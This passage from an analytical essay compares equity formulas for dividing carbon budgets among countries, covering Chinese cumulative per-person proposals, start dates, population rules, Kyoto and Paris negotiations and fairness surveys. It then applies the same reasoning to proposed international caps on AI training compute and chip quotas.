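| Emitted so far | 40 | 30 |
| Left | −29 | 81 |

A owes 29 billion tonnes. B is entitled to emit 81 billion more, but the atmosphere can take only 52 billion, so B could not use its full entitlement even if A stopped emitting immediately. A will not stop immediately, and if it emits the 12 billion tonnes it would have had under convergence, it must buy 41 billion tonnes of allowances from B, 29 billion for the debt and 12 billion for its future emissions. At $20 a tonne, that costs about $820 billion. B then emits 40 billion tonnes, as it would have under convergence.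 Total emissions are the same under both rules, and the only difference is that A pays B the $820 billion.

The Chinese proposals accept this consequence. They separate a country's entitlement from its actual emissions, so high emitters may continue to emit heavily if they pay. Although the cumulative formula is stated in tonnes, it is therefore mainly a claim to money and technology.

### The Chinese carbon budgets

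Yu (2015) credits the idea of cumulative emission rights per person to a group of Chinese papers from 2009, the year of the Copenhagen climate conference. Their authors worked at different institutions and used different arguments to reach the same formula.

The Development Research Center of the State Council advises China's cabinet. An English text of its proposal, *Greenhouse gas emissions reduction* (2016), praises the Kyoto Protocol's trading system but notes criticisms that the treaty covers too few emissions and gives developing countries little incentive to join. Applying the standard economics of pollution, the center argued that a country that emits more per person than the world average imposes a net harm on one that emits less, and uses up room the other will need for its own emissions. It therefore proposed that governments clearly define each country's entitlement and then let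 countries trade. Because emissions stay in the atmosphere so long, it said the entitlement has to cover past emissions too. In principle the center would count from the Industrial Revolution, but it accepted that governments might have to negotiate a later date because early records are poor.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences based its proposal on human needs. Its researchers, who circulated a first version at the New Delhi climate conference in 2002, held that emission rights belong to individuals, not nations, and that basic needs come first. In *Towards a global climate regime*, Pan and Chen set the allowance at 2.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year from 1900 to 2050, assuming that world emissions would fall to half their 2005 level by 2050. Each country's budget is this figure multiplied by 151 years and by its 2005 population. The academy then adjusted the budgets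 for climate, geography and natural resources, changing them by −20 to +78 percent. China's budget fell only slightly, from 459 to 452 billion tonnes.

Pan, Chen and Li calculated countries' carbon debts in *Balancing the carbon budget*. The United States had overdrawn its budget by 3.2 times and Britain by 2.7, while China had used 28 percent of its budget to date and India 10 percent. Indebted countries would first use their future allowances to cover their debts, which would be enough for Italy and Romania. The others would need 389 billion tonnes from developing countries to cover their past debts and 121 billion more to meet their citizens' basic needs up to 2050.

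The prices in this scheme vary with what governments knew. Debtors would voluntarily pay $5 a tonne for emissions before 1990, when climate change was not yet an issue in international politics. They would pay a compulsory $10 a tonne for emissions from 1990 to 2004, and a compulsory $5 for future basic needs. The three payments come to $3.25 trillion, although the article's printed total is $4.15 trillion. Charging less for the early emissions is a sensible compromise on past ignorance, because it reduces the debt for them without cancelling it.

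Ding's group, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, first chose a limit for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of 470 parts per million in 2050. The level in 2005 was about 380. After allowing for absorption by oceans and land, and subtracting expected emissions from land use, they found that the world could emit 1,278 billion tonnes from fossil fuels between 2006 and 2050, or 4.36 tonnes per person per year. For each year from 1900 to 2005, they gave each country an allowance equal to the world's average emissions per person multiplied by the country's population that year.

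The United States was entitled to emit 116 billion tonnes from 1900 to 2050 and had already emitted that much by 1963. By 2005 it had emitted 315 billion, so it owed 199 billion, or about $4 trillion at $20 a tonne. Britain had used up its entitlement by 1957, Germany by 1969 and France by 1999. Ding and colleagues found 30 countries in debt, including oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Another 33 would have to reduce their emissions, and 63, including China, would have to slow the growth of theirs. The remaining 80, including India, Brazil and the least developed countries, could let emissions grow as before.

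He Jiankun and colleagues at Tsinghua University had argued since 2004 for comparing cumulative emissions per person. The university's calculations cover 1850 to 2005. The calculations supported the objection to convergence described above, because a country that industrialises late needs a certain total of emissions to do so, whatever it emits in any one year.

The social scientists and the Development Research Center combined their proposals in a chapter of *Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011), a joint paper by experts from Brazil, South Africa, India and China (the BASIC countries), whose ministers had asked for it. The combined proposal fixed the population at its 2000 level and allowed 1,440 billion tonnes for 2000 to 2049, which gave about an even chance of staying below 2 degrees of warming.

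| Proposal | Start date | Population used | Left for China (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Social Sciences | 1900 | 2005 | 364, for 2005–2050 |
| Ding and colleagues | 1900 | Each year's own to 2005, then 2005 | 403, for 2006–2050 |
| Chinese chapter of the joint paper | 1900, with 1850 and 1970 as alternatives | 2000 | 427, for 2000–2049 |
| Indian chapter of the joint paper | 1850, with 1970 as an alternative | 2000 | 429, for 2000–2049 |

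The results are closer than they look, because the periods differ and China emitted a lot between 2000 and 2005. The world budgets also nearly agree, at 2.40 tonnes per person per year for Ding's group (the total they used divided by the 2005 population) and 2.33 for the social scientists.

Equal cumulative shares did not benefit all four BASIC countries. In the Indian chapter, which uses this formula, South Africa had only 7 billion tonnes left for 50 years, less than two decades of emissions at its 2005 rate. The South African experts proposed a different rule that also counted each country's wealth and level of development. It gave South Africa 29 billion tonnes and raised Brazil's allowance from 61 billion to 113 billion, but cut India's from 391 billion to 236 billion. The joint paper suggested that developing countries with spare allowances could help those without. Brazil's experts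 kept using contribution to warming as their measure and calculated no future budgets.

Chinese authors denied that the measure favours China. Winkler and colleagues include a calculation that China would emit 490 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2049, more than its budget, if its economy and emissions followed Japan's path from 1967 to 2007. On that path, the budget would constrain China, though China would still receive more than any other country. Chinese researchers did not base their claims on the formula alone. Ding and colleagues concluded in 2010 that China could argue for 403 to 477 billion tonnes between 2006 and 2050. Their version of the formula gave China about 330 billion tonnes under a limit of 450 parts per million and 403 billion under 470. The upper part of the range came from a forecast of what China would need rather than from equal shares.

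### The start date

The start date affects the results more than any other choice in the formula. The Chinese chapter of the joint paper gives the emissions each country or group would have left for 2000 to 2049 under three start dates.

| Billion tonnes left | From 1850 | From 1900 | From 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I | −269 | −239 | 9 |
| China | 435 | 427 | 363 |
| India | 394 | 388 | 332 |
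| South Africa | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Moving the start date from 1850 to 1900 changes little for these groups, but it matters a great deal to Britain, which emitted about 450 tonnes per person in the second half of the 19th century, nearly as much as Ding's group allots to each person for 1900 to 2050. Moving it to 1970 eliminates the Annex I debt and leaves these countries 9 billion tonnes, but they had been emitting about 13 billion a year, so the remainder would have lasted less than a year. Any of the three dates therefore supports the conclusion that rich countries had used up their share by 2000. How much they owe is far less certain. At $20 a tonne, the payment for their excess up to 1999 is $8.0 trillion counting from 1900 and $5.0 trillion counting from 1970.

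The joint paper defends 1970 as roughly the time when governments began to discuss global warming. The Chinese chapter makes two arguments against starting in 1990. The first is that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities dates from 1992 and refers to harm already done, so it cannot cover only emissions from 1990 onwards. The second is that gases emitted before 1990 still cause harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes a particular starting year. Ding and colleagues chose 1900 because earlier data were unreliable, and they conceded that rich countries had some grounds for a later date, since poorer countries had benefited from rich countries' technology.

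If the count starts in the present, the formula divides only the remaining emissions among countries by population. The German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed this in 2009, with a limit of 750 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2010 to 2050. The United States would have received about 35 billion tonnes, enough for six years at its 2005 rate, and its emissions before 2010 would not have counted against it.

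Discounting makes older emissions count for less, which avoids a single cut-off date. At 2 percent a year, a tonne emitted in 1900 counts in 2022 as 9 percent of a tonne, and one emitted in 1970 as 36 percent. The discount can reflect both the decay of the gas and the better technology available to countries that develop later. It makes the start date less important, but negotiators would have to agree on the rate.

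### Which population to count

If allowances follow current population, a country can increase its share by growing, at the expense of countries with stable populations. Few couples would have a child to raise their country's allowance, but a government might become less willing to pay for family planning. Singer proposed using the United Nations' projected population for a future year, such as 2050. This removes the reward for growth beyond the projection and still allows for countries where many young people will soon have children.

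The Chinese proposals fix future shares at the population of 2000 or 2005. This removes the incentive to increase population, but it disadvantages countries with young, growing populations. Nigeria had 141 million people in 2005, and its population has grown by more than half since, but its allowance would stay the same. Under the proposals, rights belong to individuals, yet a Nigerian born in 2010 adds nothing to Nigeria's budget. Pan and Chen answer that the aim is to protect the present generation's rights, and that controlling population growth is itself a way to slow climate change. This answer suits China, which had limited births for decades.

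The results also depend on which population figures are used for past years. Ding's group used each year's actual population, and China had a larger share of the world's people in the past than in 2005. Applying the 2005 population to their figures for the whole period lowers China's entitlement by about 21 billion tonnes and raises India's by about 19 billion. Britain's debt grows from 28 billion tonnes to about 33 billion, because Britain had more than 2 percent of the world's population in the early 20th century and has less than 1 percent now. Using each year's population is fairer for past emissions, because the people who emitted in 1920 had a claim to a share in 1920.

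### Exports

All of these budgets count emissions against the country where they occur. According to Pan and Chen, making goods for export produced 30 percent of China's emissions, so China could argue that part of its total should be attributed to customers in Europe and America.

The Chinese chapter of the joint paper supports charging importing countries for the carbon in past imports but not future ones. Before countries had budgets, export prices didn't include the cost of the carbon, so the importing country should in theory be charged for it, although the chapter calls this almost impossible to measure. Once every country has a budget, a factory must pay for its allowances and will pass the cost on to its customers, so nobody needs to trace the carbon in each shipment. This works only if every country takes part, because otherwise factories can move to places without a budget. The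 correction would also be smaller than the Chinese figure suggests, since Beynon and colleagues found that counting emissions by consumption barely changes the developed countries' share.

### Rich people in poor countries

An equal per-person rule is justified in terms of individuals, but it gives the allowances to governments and doesn't require them to share the allowances equally. A poor farmer's low emissions reduce the national average, which may allow a factory owner in the capital to emit more. Emissions per person can vary widely within a country. Ding and colleagues report that in 2006 they were about 9 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Shanghai and Tianjin, close to Japan's level, though part of this came from industry that served the rest of China.

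In 2009 Shoibal Chakravarty and colleagues proposed setting national targets by counting high emitters wherever they live, so that a wealthy person in Shanghai would add as much to China's obligations as one in Chicago would to America's. Ding's group rejected the plan because it would have allowed each American three times the emissions of each Chinese person between 2004 and 2030. They were right that the plan ignored past emissions, and a low national average does have some bearing on what a state owes. But they judged the plan by national averages, and it was designed to count the individual emissions those averages hide. If the right to emit belongs to individuals, as the Academy of Social Sciences claimed, it is hard to see why a rich person should be exempt because his neighbours are poor.

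*The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2008) sets out the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which assigns obligations to states but accounts for inequality within them. It calculates each country's obligation from its capacity to pay and its responsibility for emissions, excluding the income and emissions of people below a development threshold. India's obligation would therefore depend only on the income and emissions of its wealthy minority.

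The threshold reflects a distinction that Agarwal and Narain had already drawn between the survival emissions of the poor and the luxury emissions of the rich. Under an equal allowance, a tonne from a cooking stove counts the same as a tonne from a heated swimming pool. Ding and colleagues used the distinction to defend China's emissions. In 2006, industry and construction used 44 percent of China's energy and 18 percent of America's, while homes and transport used 39 percent of China's and 58 percent of America's. The average American used more than twice as much energy for transport alone as the average Chinese person used for everything. Americans therefore had more consumption they could give up, but some of China's industrial emissions may not have served basic needs, since steel can go into a luxury hotel as well as a hospital.

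The Academy of Social Sciences' plan gave basic needs some protection by letting indebted countries buy allowances for their citizens' necessities at the lower price. A progressive carbon tax would apply to emissions above their budgets. After these purchases, the average American could emit 7.6 tonnes a year, compared with 1.6 tonnes per person in the selling countries. Pan and colleagues presented this gap as evidence of how much rich countries had taken, but it is also a result of their plan. Sellers would get money but lose room to emit, so the exchange is fair to poor people only if the money helps them develop with less carbon.

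### Room to grow

Data can partly answer whether equal cumulative shares would leave developing countries enough room to grow. In *Climate Fairness and Growth*, a March working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026) calculated shares for 162 countries and compared them with the emissions that growth would require. For each year from 1850 to 2022, they compared a country's emissions with its population share of the world total, as Ding's group did, and discounted older emissions by 2 percent a year. They added the resulting surplus or deficit to the country's population share of the 500 billion tonnes of further emissions that would give an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. Most advanced economies had strongly negative shares, while most low- and lower-middle-income countries still had some emissions left.

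The second step used data on income and emissions from 1950 onwards. In advanced economies, a 1 percent rise in income per person went with a 0.86 percent rise in emissions per person in 1950, but only about 0.35 percent by 2022. In most developing countries, the link grew stronger over that period as they industrialised. The economists then assumed that every country below the advanced economies' average income in 2022 would grow to reach that level in 2050. In one scenario, each group of countries kept to its own historical pattern. In the other, all of them followed the advanced economies' pattern from 2023, as if they had received the technology overnight. Hale and colleagues call the second scenario implausible but use it to see how much technology could achieve.

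In the first scenario, some countries had spare allowances totaling 180 billion tonnes, while demand for extra allowances was 1,073 billion. Of this demand, 586 billion came from countries whose growth would exceed their shares, 282 billion from old debts, and 205 billion from the future needs of countries that were in debt but not yet rich. The spare allowances covered 17 percent of demand, or 38 percent with technology transfer.

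Low-income countries all had large enough shares, largely because they have emitted so little. The shortage was mostly in middle-income countries. Many in the Middle East, Eastern Europe and East Asia would exceed their shares even with the better technology, but it made a large difference for India, Indonesia and Egypt. This fits the Indian experts' warning in the 2011 joint paper that most developing countries would never be able to use their full entitlement.

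The growth target of roughly $44,000 per person is extremely ambitious, since a country that starts at $2,000 would have to grow by nearly 12 percent a year for 28 years. The 17 percent is therefore better read as a measure of how far the budget falls short of full equality by 2050 than as a forecast. For a developing country that wants to grow, the size of the world budget matters more than how quickly it hopes to catch up. When Hale and colleagues lowered the target to $30,000, coverage rose only to 22 percent, or 43 percent with technology transfer. Relaxing the temperature limit to an even chance of staying below 2 degrees raised coverage to 82 percent, or 157 percent with technology transfer.

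## What these arguments achieved in climate negotiations

Developing countries used emissions per person and past emissions to argue that they should stay free of binding limits, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set none for them. Several also used these arguments to seek a formula that would give each country its share of what the world could still emit, but no climate treaty has divided emissions among countries by population or by history.

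### The Kyoto exemption

Governments agreed on the exemption before they discussed any targets. In the Berlin Mandate of April 1995, the decision that opened the Kyoto negotiations, they promised to introduce no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Their reasons included the convention's points about past emissions and emissions per person, but they gave no figures or thresholds for either.

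At Kyoto, some industrialised countries tried to reopen the question of whether developing countries should limit their emissions. New Zealand proposed that developing countries agree to accept limits after the first round of targets, and the draft treaty contained an article that would have let them accept limits voluntarily. China, India and other developing countries opposed both ideas, and the chairman dropped the article on the last night. The final targets bound only industrialised countries, which had bargained over percentage changes from their 1990 emissions.

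It is hard to say how much the metrics contributed to this result. Developing countries could have blocked any agreement, and their poverty was a strong argument by itself. The exemption also didn't follow the metrics closely. They helped to justify a line that governments had drawn on other grounds. Annex I listed OECD members and former communist states, so Romania had a target while Qatar and Singapore, both far richer, had none. Any threshold based on emissions per person would have included Qatar before Romania.

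The exemption also kept the United States, then the largest emitter, out of the treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind the United States without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001. By the second round of targets, which began in 2013, Canada had withdrawn and Japan and Russia had declined to take part. The remaining targets covered only about 15 percent of world emissions.

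The European Union came closest to using a per-person formula when it divided its joint Kyoto target among its 15 members. Their governments consulted a Dutch method in which emissions from homes, transport and light industry would converge on an equal amount per person by 2030, with separate rules for power stations and heavy industry. Although the countries were fairly similar and already shared a budget and a court, they used the method only as a guide in their negotiations. The targets they agreed on differed from its results, letting Portugal increase its emissions by 27 percent and requiring Luxembourg to cut its own by 28 percent.

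### Pledges instead of shares

The Chinese carbon budgets appeared in time for the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, but the conference did not discuss dividing a world budget. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord, under which industrialised countries would submit emission targets and developing countries would submit actions. Each government chose its own target or actions. China offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. Such a target lets emissions rise as the economy grows. If output grew by 8 percent a year over those 15 years, total emissions could rise by about three-quarters even with a 45 percent cut per unit of output.

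China also resisted a goal of halving world emissions by 2050. Combined with targets for rich countries, that goal would have created the "trap" that Ding's group described.

A year later in Cancún, governments agreed to work towards a world goal for 2050 on the basis of "equitable access to sustainable development". India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had promoted this wording over access to "carbon space", which sounded like a right to pollute. The Cancún decision also states that developed countries must take the lead because of their "historical responsibility". These were gains in language, but governments could agree on "equitable access" because it didn't commit them to any method of measuring it. When experts from the four BASIC countries tried to define it in 2011, they produced several incompatible formulas. A UN workshop on the phrase in 2012 didn't lead to an agreed formula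 either.

At the 2011 Durban talks, governments decided that the next agreement would apply to all countries. In 2013 the African Group, which negotiates for the continent's governments, proposed that countries compare pledges against a common set of indicators, including past emissions, capability and development needs. The proposal failed, as did Brazil's request that year for an official calculation.

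The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention Annex I. Every country must submit a climate pledge and update it, but none is legally required to meet its pledge. The agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and adds "in the light of different national circumstances", wording the United States and China had agreed on in 2014. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) describes a tension between this principle and the agreement's expectation that each country will do more as its capacity grows.

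Governments must explain why they consider their pledges fair, but each may choose the measure that suits it. India can cite its emissions per person, and a rich country can cite the size of its percentage cut. This system left developing countries free from imposed limits, but it left rich countries free from them too. Most pledges measure cuts against a country's own past emissions, so they preserve grandfathering without any government having to defend it. In 2025 China pledged its first absolute cut, of 7 to 10 percent below its peak by 2035, which is also measured from a high baseline.

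### China's changing numbers

When governments signed the climate convention in 1992, China's fossil fuel emissions were a little over 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, about half the world average. China passed the world average in the mid-2000s and the European Union's average during the 2010s. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), the Australian national science agency's summary of the newest international accounts, attributes 32 percent of this year's 38.2 billion tonnes to China, 13 percent to the United States, 8 percent to India and 6 percent to the EU. That is about 9 tonnes per person in China and 5 in the EU. The world average has stayed just below 5 tonnes for more than a decade, according to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita* (2026).

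China's cumulative emissions have grown just as fast relative to Europe's. *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) adds up carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, cement and land use since 1850. China's total was 41 percent of that of today's 27 EU members in 1992 and 80 percent in 2015. By the end of 2023 it was larger, at 312 billion tonnes to their 303 billion. At this year's rates, China's lead grows by about 10 billion tonnes a year.

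These are all national totals or current averages. Combining past emissions with population gives a very different picture.

| Carbon dioxide per person | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil emissions in 2026 (tonnes) | 14 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Years until an equal share of the remaining 1.5-degree budget runs out | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Emissions since 1850, divided by present population (tonnes) | 1,570 | 682 | 227 | 45 (fossil fuels only) |

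The middle row shows each person's equal share, about 18 tonnes, of the 150 billion tonnes that the world can still emit for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. By this forward-looking measure, China is worse off than Europe because it would use up its share sooner. In the bottom row, each person in China accounts for a third as much as each person in the EU. China would need more than a century to catch up if emissions and populations stayed as they are.

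China can still argue from cumulative emissions per person and point to the larger American total. Evans and Viisainen found that China may never match that total if both countries' emissions fall as the International Energy Agency expects under current policies. But China can no longer use annual emissions per person against Europe, or claim that Europe has contributed more to warming in total.

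Beynon and colleagues reject cumulative emissions per person as a measure of responsibility because it ignores a country's size. If a country of a million people and a country of a billion have the same cumulative emissions per person, the measure makes them equally responsible, and each person in the small country would have to pay a thousand times as much. This is a good reason not to use the average directly as a country's share of a bill. The objection doesn't apply to the Chinese budget formula, which already accounts for population.

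Even that formula may not protect China for much longer. By the end of 2024 the world had emitted about 320 tonnes for every living person, so China's 227 tonnes per person are less than an equal share of past emissions, but an equal share of a smaller, safer total would be lower. Beynon and colleagues describe a 2020 calculation by the economist Jason Hickel, who set the limit at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a level the atmosphere passed in about 1990. Hickel found that Annex I countries were responsible for 90 percent of emissions above countries' fair shares up to 2015, but noted that China would soon exceed its own share. Ritchie (2026), in *Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?*, counts China and the Gulf states among the countries with the largest excess. The Annex II countries, with 16 percent of the world's people, still account for 60 to 66 percent of excess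 emissions, but their share has fallen steadily for a decade.

### India and Africa

India benefits from nearly every measure that helped China in the 1990s. It has the lowest emissions per person of the major economies, according to Down To Earth's *India recorded highest rise in GHG emissions globally during 2023-24*. Its fossil-fuel emissions since 1850 come to about 45 tonnes per current resident, compared with about 200 in China. It would also gain from a rule that attributed colonies' emissions to the countries that ruled them. Beynon and colleagues cite an estimate that this would reduce India's historical total by 15 percent and raise Britain's by 70 percent, although it would barely change the shares of rich and poor countries as groups.

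African countries have an even stronger claim. Low-income countries, most of which are in Africa, produced 2 to 4 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2024. Counting emissions from a late start date weakens China's claim but barely affects theirs. The nine developing countries in the G20 group of large economies, which include China, India and Brazil, produced 40 percent in the same period, about two-thirds of the developing world's total. The term "developing countries" therefore poorly describes the countries that have contributed little.

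India's advantage may shrink as China's did. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that emissions are likely to fall this year in China, the United States and the EU but rise by 4.4 percent in India. India's emissions have grown by an average of 3.5 percent a year over the past decade. At that rate, with population growth of just under 1 percent a year, its emissions per person would reach today's world average in about 30 years. A country that bases its case on current emissions per person should expect to lose it as its economy grows, while a case based on cumulative emissions lasts much longer.

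### Fairness and self-interest

The countries that favoured each metric usually stood to gain from it. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, tested how closely support matched self-interest. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people working on international climate policy, and 230 responded. Respondents judged how strongly the EU, the G77 and China, Russia and the United States would support each of four rules. The economists separately used an energy model to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020 if the world cut emissions to 15 percent below the forecast.

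| Respondents who expected high support for the rule | EU | G77 and China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 51% | 29% | 61% |
| Costs in proportion to current emissions | 78% | 61% | 41% |
| Costs in proportion to national income | 56% | 66% | 30% |
| *Cheapest rule in the model* | *Current emissions* | *Equal per person* | *National income* |

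The positions that respondents expected the EU and Russia to take matched those parties' costs, but the match was much poorer for the United States and for the G77 and China. Respondents thought the United States least likely to support the rule that would cost it least, and they expected the G77 and China to support two expensive rules slightly more than the cheapest one. Lange and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of past emissions when they judged the polluter-pays rule, or of present incomes instead of those forecast for 2020. This is plausible because an income rule would have cost the United States far more in 2004. But they offered the explanation after seeing the results, so the survey is weaker evidence of self-interest for these parties than for Europe. It also measured the parties' reputations rather than their positions, and only about ten respondents lived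 in the United States.

*On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reports that respondents saw self-interest behind the American, Russian and developing-country positions but thought the EU acted out of fairness and to help the talks. Yet the position they expected the EU to take followed its costs exactly. The EU's better reputation is probably due in part to the makeup of the sample, since over a third of respondents lived there and people tended to credit their own region with better motives. Respondents also took a kinder view of regions that backed the rule they preferred themselves. A government can apparently use a fairness argument that serves its interests and still convince people who already share the principle.

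Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010), in *A Fair Share*, surveyed ordinary citizens instead, putting the same questions to 909 Americans online and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009. Respondents were told to assume that the world had agreed to cut emissions by 60 percent, so the only question was how to divide the cost. Each person made four choices between pairs of options, which differed in the yearly cost to the household and in which of four burden-sharing rules applied. The economists used these choices to calculate how much households would pay to have one rule rather than an average of all four.

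| Costs shared according to | Cost to the United States and similar countries | Americans' value of the rule | Cost to China and similar countries | Chinese value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | +$141 |
| Emissions above an equal amount per person | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | +$9 | 29% | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | +$22 | 40% | −$154 |

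The Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly by what they would cost China. The Americans preferred the two cheapest rules for the United States, but cost alone does not explain why they disliked the equal per-person rule more than the historical one, which would have cost them more. Republicans disliked the equal per-person rule most, at −$39, compared with −$12 for Democrats. The Chinese respondents didn't like that rule either, and their government's advisers had similar reservations. China's emissions per person were already at or above the world average, so equal shares helped China only if they counted past emissions.

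Chinese respondents also cared far more about the choice of rule. The gap between their most and least favoured rules was worth about $295 a year to a household, or 2 percent of its income, compared with $44 for Americans. Yet Chinese respondents said they would pay only about $100 for the 60 percent cut itself, while Americans said about $340. Carlsson and colleagues take this as a sign of deeply held views about fairness. Some caution is warranted about the size of the gap, because the Chinese sample was entirely urban and respondents may not have believed that anyone would collect the money. All respondents also saw how the rules would divide the costs before choosing, which may have encouraged them to think about their own country's bill.

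Neither survey tested whether hearing a fairness argument changes anyone's mind. The results suggest that a country rarely accepts a metric that would place the burden on it. The income rule came second in both countries, which makes it a more promising compromise than either country's favourite, although it would also have required more of China as it grew richer.

### The court's opinion

Historical responsibility had more success in court than in the negotiations. In 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous but non-binding opinion. The court held that states must do more than submit a pledge. Each state must make its best efforts, which the court assesses by a standard of "due diligence", the care that can reasonably be expected of a state in its position.

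Jennifer Bansard of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, notes that this standard varies with each country's historical contribution to cumulative emissions, level of development and national circumstances, among other things. Under the Paris Agreement governments may choose their own measure of fairness, but according to the court they may not leave out their past emissions. The court also considered it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution, including its historical emissions.

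The court did not say how to weigh past emissions against development, and it set no start date, population rule or national share, so a country accused of doing too little could still dispute all of these. The opinion also does not protect China as the 1992 lists did. The court places countries along a range and their positions change as they develop, so China's growing capacity raises the standard it must meet. Its historical emissions now count too. The Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, objected that treating countries as points on a spectrum distorts the basic structure of the climate treaties, which rests on the division between developed and developing countries.

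## Which compute caps would leave something to divide

Per-person and historical formulas divide a fixed quantity among countries. Some of the best-known proposals for limiting compute don't set a total to divide. They cap the size of any single training run at the same level everywhere, so one country's runs don't reduce what another country may do. A cap on total compute would require someone to decide how much each country gets, and equity metrics can help with that decision.

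### The same ceiling for everyone

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring safeguards for those above 10²¹. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers AI an extinction risk, later published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Owners would have to put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

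*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification. The four that set thresholds are the MIRI draft, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path*, in which Miotti and colleagues set a much higher ceiling than Miotti had in 2023. The last column below shows how long 50,000 H100s would take to reach each ceiling, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

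| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Time for 50,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 6 hours |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 6 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | none given | 2 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 months |

A low ceiling makes countries more equal than a high one does. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a country with only 1,000 H100s could train the largest permitted model in 12 days, while the leading developers would have to use far less compute per model than they already do. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. The largest training runs at the start of 2026 were close to 10²⁷ FLOP, so a ceiling at that level would have let the leaders continue much as before, at a scale few other countries could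 reach.

None of these ceilings limits the number of runs. A country with a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 17 minutes, while one with 1,000 could complete about 30 a year. Developers learn from repeated experiments, so the country with more chips would keep an advantage. The MIRI draft could limit the number of runs in practice, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing. If they approved only a limited number each year, the approvals would become a quota, and other governments would have reason to ask for a share.

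The two drafts with the lowest ceiling differ on existing models. Miotti's treaty would ban the possession and use of systems above the ceiling as well as their development, so the leading countries would have to give up their best models. The MIRI draft would let owners keep and run them. Anyone can download some of these models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but companies keep many others private. No other country could use as much compute to train a rival. The MIRI draft therefore grandfathers existing models, even though its limit on new training is the same for everyone.

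Miotti expects governments to lower the ceiling over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the ceiling fell at the same rate, a country that trained its first large model after four years could use only about an eightieth of the original limit. China has complained that convergence gives late developers smaller allowances. A similar complaint would be much weaker here, because better algorithms would let the latecomer build an equally capable model with less compute.

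The ceiling could also rise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit, probably in steps. Countries with many chips could use each increase immediately, while others would first have to buy more chips. Finke would also let governments withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. Countries that could not build such a data centre would gain little from this right.

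Under these drafts, countries that are behind would get access to technology rather than a quota. Miotti's treaty commits governments to work "in good-faith" towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but it gives no amounts or deadlines. Under the more specific MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and the authorities would normally refuse sales to non-members. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get because every sale would need the consent of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of making them.

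Scher and colleagues reasonably worry that a country might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. But for a country that hopes to make its own chips, the rules on chipmaking would matter more than the ceiling on training. Its government could argue, as developing countries did about emissions, that today's producers faced no such limits when they built their factories. Calculating compute per person would not settle that argument, because it is a claim to equal treatment.

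One clause of the MIRI draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent stockpiling. The limit would leave enough to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". These new chips could be divided among countries, but the draft has no rule for doing so.

### A quota of chips for each country

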